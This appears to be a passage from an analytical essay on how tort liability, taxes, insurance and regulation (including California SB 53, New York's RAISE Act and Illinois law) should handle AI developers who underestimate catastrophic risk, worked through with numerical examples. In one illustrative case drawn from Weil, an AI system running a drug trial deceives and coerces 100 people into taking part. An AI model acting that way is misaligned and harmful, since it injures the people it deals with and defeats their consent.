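The law professor Eric Posner suggested in a 2003 paper that optimists treat small probabilities as zero. Suppose the developer in the running example ignores any risk of 1 in 625 or less. Spending 25 on care reduces the risk to that level, so the developer expects to pay no damages and a total of 25. If it spent 20, it would expect a total of 30, so its moderate optimism leads it to take too much care. A stronger optimist that ignores risks of 1 in 100 or less stops expecting damages once it spends 10, so it takes too little care. Both developers still underestimate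 the full cost of a release, so they release too many models. They would also release too many under a negligence rule, but so would unbiased developers.

In 2007, the law professor Joshua Teitelbaum modelled how ambiguity affects the care an injurer takes. An injurer faces ambiguity when it does not trust its own estimate of the odds, which fairly describes anyone estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. In the model, an optimist responds by giving extra weight to the best outcome and a pessimist by giving extra weight to the worst. More ambiguity generally makes the optimist less careful.

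If a developer gives half its weight to the possibility that nothing will go wrong, it behaves as if k were 1/2 and spends 15.9 on care under strict liability. If a court applying negligence required care of 20, the developer would spend 20, because it would otherwise expect to pay 23.8. Teitelbaum found that neither rule is generally efficient under ambiguity, but that ambiguity undermines negligence less than strict liability.

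Franzoni (2022), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, recommends strict liability with damages above the harm when the injurer is the more optimistic party. The injurer and the victim disagree about the probability of harm, and both beliefs are reasonable because the evidence does not settle the matter. Moving a possible loss to the party who thinks it less likely makes both feel better off, so the recommendation has little to do with correcting mistakes. An optimistic developer thinks a promise of large damages will cost it little, while a worried public values the promise highly.

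For strict liability with damages of d, Franzoni adds up the costs that the two parties expect:

cost of care + p_V × h + (p_I − p_V) × d.

The last term is negative when the developer is more optimistic than the victims, so larger damages reduce the total until they induce too much care. Suppose the victims think the probability of harm is 1/x² when the developer spends x on care, and the developer thinks it is half that. The total is lowest when damages are 16,000, four times the harm, and the developer spends 25.2 on care. Damages of only twice the harm would correct an error of this size. Franzoni's figure is higher because the damages also serve as a kind of wager between the parties.

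Two people who bet on a race can both expect to win, but that is weak evidence that the bet does any good. Franzoni therefore also requires that a change in the law make both sides better off under at least one shared belief about the risk. A moderate increase in damages can pass this test, but a very large one may fail because it would induce more care than any belief about the risk could justify.

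When the injurer is more pessimistic than the victim, Franzoni prefers a negligence rule with a standard of care based on the victim's beliefs. This gives AI developers a reason to sound more worried than the public, because a developer that met the standard would then pay nothing for any remaining harm. Franzoni assumes that beliefs are known and cannot be manipulated, which is hard to accept for companies that publish so many statements about risk. The paper mentions AI among the new products that consumers may reasonably be sceptical about, and suggests that in such cases damages greater than the harm would benefit both consumers and industry.

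Barbara Luppi and Francesco Parisi come close to the opposite conclusion. *Beyond Liability* (Parisi and Luppi 2009) considered exempting people from liability for errors of optimism. It noted that people take excessive risks despite the threat of liability, even when they have accurate statistics. *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors* (Luppi and Parisi 2013) attributed the problem to two biases. People think they are better than average, so they misjudge the risk, and they do not notice their own bias, so they cannot fully correct for it. It concluded that "forgiving" optimists was the best policy in some circumstances. The published version, which has the same title (Luppi and Parisi 2016), concluded that forgiving them may often be the best policy.

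Forgiving a developer's liability is easiest to defend when victims can protect themselves. Suppose a developer will spend 10 on care regardless of the damages it faces, leaving expected harm of 40, and its customers could cut that harm to 10 by spending 5 on precautions. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to take those precautions, so the total cost is 50. If they had to bear the loss themselves, they would take the precautions and the total would fall to 25.

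Luppi and Parisi's 2016 paper also favours comparative negligence, which reduces a careless victim's damages, over contributory negligence, which eliminates them. The choice could matter when a user ignores a warning about an AI product, but it matters much less when a model helps to start an epidemic, because the victims could have done little to protect themselves.

The conflicting advice comes mostly from different assumptions, which are easier to compare for a single developer with k = 1/2.

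| Approach | Advice | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | Strict liability, with damages of twice the harm | The developer is wrong, and the court knows by how much |
| Teitelbaum | Negligence, with a standard of 20 | The court can work out the right standard |
| Franzoni | Strict liability, with damages of four times the harm | The developer and the victims both hold reasonable beliefs |
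| Luppi and Parisi | Sometimes no liability for the error | Liability does little to correct optimism |

The case for forgiveness is weakest for AI catastrophes, since most victims would be strangers. Franzoni assumes that people can reasonably disagree about the risk, which is plausible for such disasters because nobody has the evidence to settle how likely they are. The assumption is much less plausible when a developer has explained away its own bad test results. A court may struggle to tell these situations apart, but under strict liability both support damages that exceed the harm. The case for negligence depends on how well courts can set the standard of care.

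### Whether negligence avoids the problem

Under negligence, a developer can follow the court's standard without estimating the risk itself. This protects the public when the developer is moderately optimistic about the risk. In the running example, a developer meets a standard of 20 as long as it expects to lose more than 20 by ignoring the standard, which is true if k is above about 0.3.

A developer with k = 1/8 expects to pay only 15 if it spends 10 and risks liability, so it ignores the standard. Franzoni acknowledges that very optimistic injurers may choose to be negligent, but sets the case aside because a lawmaker would then prefer strict liability anyway. That answer works only if the injurer's belief is reasonable, because a developer that is wrong takes too little care under both negligence and strict liability.

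Raising damages can solve this problem with a smaller increase under negligence than under strict liability, because the damages only have to make breaking the standard look worse than meeting it. For the developer with k = 1/8, damages of about 9,500, or 2.4 times the harm, are enough under negligence, whereas strict liability requires 32,000. If this developer had assets of 10,000, it could pay 9,500 but not 32,000, so it would spend the full 20 under negligence but only 13.6 under strict liability, however high the damages.

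This advantage disappears if the court chooses the wrong standard, and courts judge precautions already knowing that harm occurred. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those deciding in advance thought it should, but 57% of those who knew that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to pay.

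Hindsight can lead courts to set too strict a standard of care, which can cause a developer to take less care. A developer with k = 1/2 expects to pay 23.8 if it ignores the standard, so it will meet a standard of 20 but not one of 25. If it expected courts to require 25, it would reduce its care from 20 to 15.9.

A court can also set the standard too low, because it depends on the developer for most of its evidence. If the only risk estimates available came from a developer with k = 1/8, a court that accepted them would conclude that 10, the amount the developer spent, was reasonable care. Ramakrishnan points out that victims may have trouble finding experts to challenge such estimates. Many independent specialists used to work for AI companies and may still own their shares, and outside testers need the companies' permission to examine their systems. Hindsight pushes the standard up, but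 there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Ramakrishnan proposes a way for victims to win some cases without such experts. If a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or that clearly violates people's expectations of safety, the jury could infer that the developer was careless. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would qualify. The developer could still try to show that it took reasonable care. The proposal would help victims less in cases of misuse, where the model may have done exactly what its user asked.

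A developer may also be negligent in deciding to release a model, although courts rarely ask whether an activity was worth the risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution would prevent, so he favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with such dangers can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court took this approach to drugs in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

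Even if Ramakrishnan is right, liability may not deter an optimistic developer. Suppose a court would hold a developer liable for releasing the model worth 25, however much care the developer took. An unbiased developer would expect a cost of 30 and withhold the model, but one with k = 1/8 would expect a cost of 15 and release it.

### When the harm would bankrupt the developer

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm, and can choose one of three safety programmes or none. The table shows the costs of each option under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

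| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Cost to society | Cost expected by an unbiased developer | Cost expected if k = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 16.3 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 53.1 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200.6 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability, the optimistic developer buys neither programme, and an unbiased developer buys only the basic one, because it can lose no more than $5 billion of the $200 billion.

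If a court applying negligence treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the unbiased developer would adopt it, because it costs $50 million and the developer would otherwise expect to lose $60 million. If the court required the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer would do better to keep the basic one and accept the expected loss of $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme too, but on these figures the incentive would not be enough. A court that insisted on the comprehensive programme would therefore get less safety than one that accepted the advanced programme. Damage to the company's reputation or executives' fear of losing their jobs could change this result.

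The optimistic developer expects to lose only $12.5 million by doing nothing, so it would adopt the basic programme if the court required only that, but would do nothing if the court required more. Ramakrishnan concedes that real defendants may be less rational than the argument assumes, but expects large companies to respond when so much is at stake. However, a company can respond rationally and still use the wrong probability.

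The article mentions one advantage of negligence liability that might counter optimism inside a company. The company's lawyers can tell executives that following the best industry practice will give it some protection in court, without having to win an argument about how dangerous the model is. They still have to convince the executives that a lawsuit is a serious possibility.

### Whether liability rewards investigation

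The discussion so far concerns a developer that has the relevant facts but misjudges them. Liability also affects whether the developer looks for those facts, and on this question the economic theory is more encouraging than much of the recent writing about AI.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether liability leads injurers to find out how dangerous their activities are. According to the summary by Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Shavell found that injurers under strict liability acquire as much information as is best for society and then take the right level of care.

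Suppose the harm a model could cause is equally likely to be 500 or 7,500, and a test would show which. As in the earlier comparison of two developers, matching care to the harm cuts the average cost from 30 to 26. Under strict liability, the test is therefore worth 4 to both an unbiased developer and society, so the developer will run it whenever doing so is worthwhile for society.

A negligence rule can make testing too attractive, as Louis Kaplow and Shavell showed in another 1992 paper. If the court's standard depends on how dangerous the model really was, a developer that hasn't tested must spend 24.7 to be sure of avoiding liability, while one that has tested spends either 10 or 24.7, an average of 17.3. A developer would therefore pay up to 7.3 for a test that saves society only about 5.2. Shavell found that the result depends on the details of the rule, including whether the court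 considers the decision to test or only the level of care.

Optimism weakens a developer's incentive to test, often when it most needs the information. Under strict liability, a developer with k = 1/8 thinks the same test would save it 2. The test would actually reduce the total cost by 6.7, even if the developer remained just as optimistic about the probability of harm afterwards. If the test cost 5, the developer would turn it down even though it was well worth running.

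Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can reduce the incentive to learn about a risk. They also assume that courts work perfectly, so running a test does not change the chance that an injurer has to pay. Ramakrishnan worries that real courts rely on the records that testing creates. A bad test result can help victims prove that the model caused their injuries. It can also show that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes the developer to punitive damages. The developer may therefore decide not to test, or not to follow up a bad result.

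This effect could lead an unbiased developer to refuse a free test that would save society about 5.8. Suppose we change the example so that victims can always prove their case if the developer ran the test, but only half the time if it did not. The developer then expects a cost of 26 with the test and 23.8 without it. It would refuse the test whenever the lack of a test record cut victims' chance of winning below about 65%.

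Shavell's analysis and Ramakrishnan's are compatible, since they apply to different kinds of harm. A family with a user's saved conversations can show what a chatbot told him without seeing the company's test results, so a developer gains less by not testing for dangerous advice. But victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that proof is especially hard if the developer published the model's weights, because it then has no logs of how people used the model. A developer can therefore face less liability if it chooses the more dangerous kind of release.

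Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Under negligence, records of thorough testing can be used against a developer, but they can also help it show that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, reasonable care is no defense, so the records offer no such protection, and evidence of what caused the harm matters even more. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence gives developers more reason to avoid evidence that they were at fault. But any rule that makes developers pay for harm discourages some investigation. Car and chemical manufacturers face similar incentives, but their regulators can require tests and reports.

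Requiring developers to publish their results makes better use of the information they already have, but it may also lead them to gather less. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that firms learn more about the risks of their products when they may keep bad news to themselves. In the earlier example, the developer skipped a test because it saw a 30% chance of a bad result. It would have run the test if it could have hidden a bad result at no cost.

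Polinsky and Shavell found the same trade-off under negligence but not under strict liability, where firms do not mind revealing the risk, probably because customers who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid a dangerous product. The strict liability finding applies less well to AI developers, which may fear that a bad result will attract regulators or lead to punitive damages.

Legislatures could penalise developers that fail to investigate, as Ramakrishnan suggests. Without such a penalty, raising damages to correct for optimism would make ignorance more attractive. In the example where a test record makes victims certain to win, a developer with k = 1/8 expects the free test to leave it 1.1 worse off under ordinary damages and 2.2 worse off if courts multiplied damages by eight.

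## Choosing between liability and regulation when developers are optimistic

Raising damages corrects for optimism only if courts know how optimistic the developer is. A regulator can instead require a certain amount of care before release, so that the decision doesn't depend on the developer's estimate of the risk. But the regulator then has to rely on its own estimate, and it knows less about each model than the developer does.

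### How much optimism it takes

The running example can show when the developer's bias leads to a worse outcome than the regulator's ignorance. Suppose half of all developers have a model that could cause harm of 500, and the other half have one that could cause harm of 13,500. As before, spending x on care reduces the probability of harm to 1/x², so developers with the less dangerous model should spend 10 and those with the more dangerous one should spend 30. The regulator knows both harm figures but can't tell which developer has which model, so it requires everyone to spend about 24.1, the right amount for the average harm of 7,000. Under strict liability, each developer knows how much harm its own model could cause but underestimates the probability.

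| Total cost | Safer developer | More dangerous developer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes the right care | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| One standard of 24.1 | 25 | 47.3 | 36.2 |
| Liability, k = 1/2 | 15.9 | 47.6 | 31.7 |
| Liability, k = 1/8 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

If developers estimate the probability at half its true value, liability costs less than the standard. All of the saving comes from the safer developer, which the standard forces to spend more than twice what it should. At an eighth of the true value, liability costs far more than the standard. The two cost the same when k is about 0.29, meaning developers underestimate the risk by a factor of about 3.5.

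The level of optimism at which liability and the standard work equally well depends on how much developers differ. For the earlier pair of models, which could do harm of 500 and 7,500, developers reach it when they underestimate the risk by a factor of about 3. If every model were equally dangerous, even slight optimism would make the standard the better tool. The space shuttle's engineers were too optimistic by a factor of about ten, well past either point, though a regulator would probably have underestimated the risk too.

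No one has measured k for AI developers, so a legislature has to choose without knowing it. The standard costs 36.2 whatever developers believe, while liability costs 30 if they are unbiased and 50 if k is 1/8. If those were the only two possibilities, the standard would have the lower expected cost whenever the chance that k is 1/8 exceeded about 31%.

This assumes that the regulator judges the average risk correctly. If it overestimated the probability of harm eightfold, it would require care of 48.2 and the average cost would be 51.2, slightly more than under liability with developers who are eight times too optimistic. Like negligence, a standard of care allows too many releases. The more dangerous developer would release any model worth more than 24.1 to it, although the full cost is 47.3.

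### Taxes, trials and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models the release decision. In the May 2026 version, a single developer sells an AI product to some or all of N identical households over two periods. The product benefits its users but may harm everybody, and the harm grows with the number of users. At the start, nobody knows how severe the harm will be. In the first period, the developer can release the product to everyone or test it on a limited group, and a larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is. In the second period, the developer either releases the product widely or withdraws it.

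The developer sincerely expects less harm than the rest of society does, and it does not change its mind when it learns that others disagree.

Even a developer with accurate beliefs would release too much, because it suffers no more of the harm than a single household does. The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the developer for the harm to everyone else. The government can collect the tax after the harm occurs, which works like strict liability, or in advance, based on the harm it expects.

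Suppose a developer must pay for any harm its product causes. Releasing the product would bring benefits of 100, all of which go to the developer, and the regulator expects harm of 150. A developer that agrees with the regulator expects to pay 150, so it does not release the product. A developer that expects harm of only 60 expects to gain 40, so it releases the product, and society loses 50 by the regulator's estimate. Liability therefore gives the best result when the developer and the regulator agree about the expected harm, but fails when they disagree.

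Charging in advance would settle the release decision in this example, because the regulator can charge 150 whatever the developer believes, but it would not settle the size of the trial. An optimistic developer expects good news from a trial and large profits afterwards, so it wants to include more people than the regulator would. In one version of the model, the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of participants. A developer that expects the later gains to be twice as large as the regulator does would then want a trial four times as big.

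To correct this, the tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers. The regulator cannot observe their beliefs, and if it asked, they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate would be right only on average, so the most optimistic developers would still run trials that were too large, and the least optimistic would run trials that were too small.

A limit on the size of the trial avoids the problem. Every developer in the model wants a larger trial than the regulator does, so they all run the largest trial allowed, and the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each one is. Once the results are in, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. If the expected harm is low enough at the start, the regulator allows a full release immediately. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the best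 outcome in their model. It works even when the developer cannot afford to pay for all the harm. A charge for realised harm fails in that case, even if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs.

A tax can have the same effect as a limit on the number of users if it confiscates the revenue of any developer that exceeds the limit. What matters is that the regulator decides how many people may use the product, instead of setting a price and letting the developer decide.

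Governments already use similar arrangements in finance. Britain's financial regulator introduced "sandboxes" in 2015, in which firms test new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as the kind of limited trial their model predicts. Anthropic's restriction was voluntary, which shows that developers sometimes limit releases without a rule. Developers in the model do this too, but they test on too many people and later release some products that do more harm than good.

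### What the result assumes

Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so when the developer and the regulator disagree, the developer is wrong by assumption. In the example, blocking the release avoids a loss of 50 if the regulator is right but gives up a gain of 40 if the developer is right. If one of them must be right, blocking is better only when the regulator has more than a 44% chance of being right. Evidence that developers tend to be optimistic raises that chance, but it doesn't show who is right in a particular case.

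Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the results of the trial. A real developer would run the trial itself and keep the logs, so it could omit or explain away a bad result. Trials with ordinary users also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If one user in a million would use a model to cause serious harm, a trial with 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of including such a user. Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, would probably be better at finding this kind of danger, but Guerreiro and colleagues model only trials with users.

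In this model, the choice between liability and regulation depends most on the assumption that the developer knows no more than the regulator. Both start out ignorant and learn from the same trial, and they differ only in their optimism. Shavell's basic model assumes instead that parties know more than the regulator and judge what they know without bias. His model therefore leaves out optimism, the main reason for this model's conclusion, and this model leaves out superior knowledge, the main reason for his.

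Guerreiro and colleagues accept this, writing that liability performs well when developers know substantially more than regulators, the two disagree little about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. In their view, American reliance on lawsuits fits those conditions, while the European Union's bans and required testing fit the opposite ones. The break-even example, in which developers are both better informed and optimistic, suggests that the choice between liability and regulation can change within a fairly narrow range of k.

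### A model in which taxes are enough

Gans (2024) views taxes and liability more favourably in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. In his model, researchers divide their effort between two technologies, either of which may be harmful, and people learn about the harm mostly by using them. A tax equal to the expected harm leads companies to adopt the right technology and researchers to work on the right one, given a technical condition on how effort turns into progress. Gans assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk, so the regulator doesn't need to ask developers what they believe.

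Gans adds two practical limits. The government can tax or ban a technology only once it knows the technology is harmful, and nobody can pay more in damages than the technology is worth. Under these conditions, liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on using the technology, and a ban on research does worst. Liability has the advantage over a tax because the threat of damages also affects companies using a technology whose harm is still uncertain.

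Bans do badly because a harmful technology may improve enough to be worth having. Suppose a technology is worth 10 today and causes harm of 15, but more research would raise its worth to 20 with the same harm. A ban would rule out a possible gain of 5. A company that must pay for the harm has a reason to keep improving the technology and to release only the better version. If the harm were 25, even the better version would not be worth having, so nothing would be lost by a ban. Gans therefore finds that the case for bans is stronger when the harm is very large, as it would be in an AI catastrophe.

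Optimism would undermine this ranking. A developer with k = 1/2 would expect to pay only 7.5 for the first version, so it would release that version at once, and society would lose 5. Gans notes that a 2023 version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues found liability to be the best policy as long as companies could pay in full. The 2026 version finds this only when developers and society also share beliefs.

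### When the regulator leans too

Both models assume that the regulator's only aim is society's welfare. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) instead models a regulator that cares about consumers and ignores companies' profits, as agencies with a legal duty to protect the public may do.

Suppose a product is worth 10 to consumers and 30 to its maker, and its expected harm is 20. Society gains 20 from it, but a regulator that ignores profits sees a loss of 10 and wants to ban it. If the company had to pay consumers a fine of 15, the regulator would see a gain of 5 and allow the product. A fine can therefore make the regulator take account of profits, but the fine requires proof of harm. Without proof, the regulator may ban products on suspicion. It may also investigate too much, partly to collect fines.

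A legislature could restrain such a regulator by limiting its budget for investigations and by allowing bans without proof only when the expected harm is very large. But Figueroa and colleagues find that the policies that make the regulator behave efficiently also remove companies' reason to look for harm. In the example, if the regulator cannot ban the product without proof, a company that finds proof only has to pay a fine of 15 as a result. If the regulator can ban it without proof, a company that finds proof can pay the fine and keep profits of 15 instead of losing everything. A regulator that is somewhat too quick to ban can therefore be useful, because companies will investigate to avoid the ban.

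This applies best to the kind of product Figueroa and colleagues mainly have in mind, one that is hard to change, such as asbestos. An AI developer that discovers a danger can often add a safeguard, so it has more to gain from looking for dangers than the maker of such a product does.

Officials may also be too cautious because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one. People injured by an approved product are easy to find, but people who would have benefited from a delayed one seldom know it. In the earlier example, the release would cost society 50 if the regulator is right and bring a gain of 40 if the developer is right. An official who took full blame for a bad approval but only a tenth of the blame for a needless delay would approve the release only if the chance of danger were below about 7%, although the right threshold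 is about 44%.

Public alarm can have the same effect. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that lay people's fear of a hazard depends heavily on how dreadful and unfamiliar it seems, whereas experts' judgments follow expected deaths more closely. AI catastrophes would seem both dreadful and unfamiliar. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives nuclear power as a warning. Weil blames American regulation for stifling it almost entirely, although it has proved much safer than coal or gas. (High construction costs and cheap gas hurt it as well.)

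Lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that courts are less vulnerable to capture because many judges in different states decide the cases, though companies can still lobby legislatures to change the law.

A captured regulator can do worse than liability would. If it accepted the estimates of developers with k = 1/8, it would set a standard of about 12 instead of 24.1, and the average cost would rise to about 60. With the same developers, the average cost under liability would be lower, at 50, because each would at least adjust its care to the harm its own model could do. The captured regulator shares the developers' optimism and also doesn't know how they differ. A regulator therefore needs a way to estimate the risk independently.

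### Weil's case for liability

Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability over negligence, argues that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems safe, so no agency can write rules that would ensure their safety. Regulation is good at making companies adopt established precautions, but liability also rewards them for discovering new ones, and AI companies employ most of the people who could make those discoveries.

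*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) cites experts' deep disagreement about AI risk as another reason to prefer liability. It argues that an approval system depends on officials' judgment of contested risks, and that politics tends to amplify the disagreement. A court can wait until somebody is hurt and does not need a consensus on how likely the injury was.

This is a good answer to disagreement among officials, but the developer still has to decide, before anyone is hurt, how much care to take, and it will use its own estimate of the risk. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Daniel Filan asked how to tell whether developers take too much risk because other people would bear the harm or because they misjudge the risk.

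Even a company that knows the odds can face a bet that is good for it but bad for everybody else. Weil's example was a company with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Weil conceded that liability alone would do little to worry a company whose leaders dismiss the danger, and mentioned Meta, where Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to buy that much cover. The developer could release the model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough capital to cover the risk. Weil expects the insurer to be more cautious than the developer.

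In principle, insurance could remove the effect of optimism completely. If the insurer estimated the risk correctly and lowered the premium for each precaution, a developer with k = 1/8 would take the right amount of care, because it would have to pay the premium whatever it believed. But the insurer would need to know the developer's model well. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could price risks so uncertain and potentially so large, and note that insurers usually cap what they will pay. Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from companies' liability policies.

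Weil admits that compulsory insurance is partly regulation. Somebody has to estimate the worst possible harm in advance and stop uninsured developers from releasing their models. The proposal therefore relies more on official judgment than liability alone would, to deal with developers' optimism.

Insurance has limits too, so Weil would also have courts award punitive damages for near misses, meaning harms that could easily have been catastrophic. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 in harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion, so it awards each participant $20 million on top of compensation. Weil argues that the jury can estimate this risk better than a regulator could have in advance, because it has seen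 how the system failed.

The award would be 200 times the compensation, far beyond what the Supreme Court usually allows. It would also be too small unless a near miss was almost certain. If one such system in ten led to a near miss and a successful lawsuit, the total award would have to be $20 billion for an unbiased developer to expect to pay $2 billion, and $160 billion for a developer with k = 1/8 to expect the same.

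Weil accepts that the scheme would fail if a catastrophe were likely to come without earlier near misses. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds several gaps. Courts could not easily enforce judgments against foreign developers with few assets in the country, and governments can often exempt themselves from lawsuits. Nobody can sue over a distorted election. A company whose published research helps its rivals catch up, and so pushes the leading developers to hurry, will not have to pay if one of those developers later causes an accident.

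### Using both tools

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one tool, whereas Weil would rely mainly on liability. Both would use the other tool to fill the gaps. Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence liability applies mainly to the present, while regulation of AI development remains weak.

Van der Merwe and colleagues want regulation to address problems that liability leaves unsolved, including developers' optimism. Liability leaves the release decision to whichever company is most confident that its model is safe, as in the unilateralist's curse. They call this a strong reason to require certain precautions from every developer of a sufficiently powerful model, whatever it thinks of the risk. In the break-even example, if the safer developers were unbiased and only the more dangerous ones had k = 1/8, the average cost under liability would still be 45,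 well above the 36.2 under the standard.

Shavell's analysis of using liability and regulation together applies almost unchanged to optimistic developers. A developer that expects to escape half of all lawsuits takes the same care as one that estimates the probability of harm at half its true value, because both expect to pay half as much in damages. Shavell's combination of liability with a lower standard than regulation alone would require therefore suits moderate optimism too. When optimism is severe, the standard should return to the level required under regulation alone, and liability no longer induces any extra care.

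| Optimism factor (k) | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both, with the best standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 36.2 | 30 (no standard needed) |
| 1/2 | 31.7 | 36.2 | 31.3 (standard of 10) |
| 1/4 | 37.8 | 36.2 | 35.8 (standard of 10) |
| 1/8 | 50 | 36.2 | 36.2 (standard of 24.1) |

Combining liability and regulation helps only a little here. The low standard of 10 corrects for the safer developers' optimism but doesn't affect the more dangerous developers, who already spend more than that because they fear damages. A higher standard would make the more dangerous developers spend more, but it would waste the safer developers' money.

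Required testing could achieve much more. If the regulator could learn from a test which models were more dangerous, it could require care of 30 from their developers and 10 from the others, and the average cost would fall to 30 however optimistic developers were. With k = 1/8, such a test would be worth up to 6.2 per developer. This benefit is separate from the one in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, where a trial informs a developer and a regulator who are equally ignorant. Here the test gives the regulator some of the developers' knowledge, which is what made liability attractive.

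Liability and regulation can also strengthen each other in court. Judges treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that ignores a regulator risks damages as well as a fine. Compliance usually counts in a developer's favour, but a developer that follows every rule may still have to pay damages if it neglected an obvious precaution. Liability can therefore cover dangers that the regulator missed.

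Companies may ask legislatures to change the law so that meeting the standard protects them from lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise caution, because developers would then have less reason to do more than the rules require. Costs could rise sharply if the standard is low because it was designed to work alongside liability. With a standard of 10 and full protection for meeting it, the more dangerous developers would cut their care to 10, and the average cost would rise from 31.3 to 80 even if they were only moderately optimistic.

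## When regulators should rely on developers' own risk assessments

The quickest way for a regulator to start forming its own estimate of the risk is to ask the developer, and much of current AI law takes this approach. How sensible this is depends on what the regulator relies on in the answer.

### Degrees of deference

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model gave useful answers to 3 of 200 questions about making a weapon. The developer also says the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack within a year, so its existing safeguards are enough. A regulator defers to the developer when it accepts such a claim without forming its own view.

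A cautious regulator might accept a developer's test results but estimate the risk itself. A more trusting one might accept the developer's risk estimate, such as 1 in 10,000, but still decide for itself whether that is low enough. Or the law might let the developer's conclusion determine its legal duty, so that a company that finds its safeguards adequate doesn't have to add more.

Regulators who accept a developer's test results rely on its private information and its honesty. If they also accept its estimate of the probability of harm, they rely on its calibration too. If they let its conclusion about whether the risk is acceptable determine what it is required to do, they also rely on its view of how much risk strangers should bear, a subject on which it has no special expertise.

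### What current laws leave to developers

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous. The developer must also describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the section sets no minimum for how much evaluation they do. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the same maximum fine for breaking the framework as for making a misleading statement.

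SB 53 defers to developers in the strongest sense, even though a California State Assembly analysis called it "very light-touch". Developers' own judgment determines what they must do. An optimistic developer can sincerely set its thresholds too high and then follow its framework faithfully. It can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nothing in the section governing these frameworks lets an official reject one for being too lax.

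Officials also depend on developers for most of the facts. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but it may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full act, the summaries sent to the office are exempt from the state's public records law.

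New York's rules are close to California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, gives officials somewhat more control over the information they receive. A new state office must agree to any change in the schedule for internal-use summaries, and it can write rules that require more information. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

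Illinois has gone further with a law, signed on 6 July, that requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, with most duties starting by 2028, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider shift towards verification.

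An auditor can confirm that a developer kept its promises even if the promises were too weak. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

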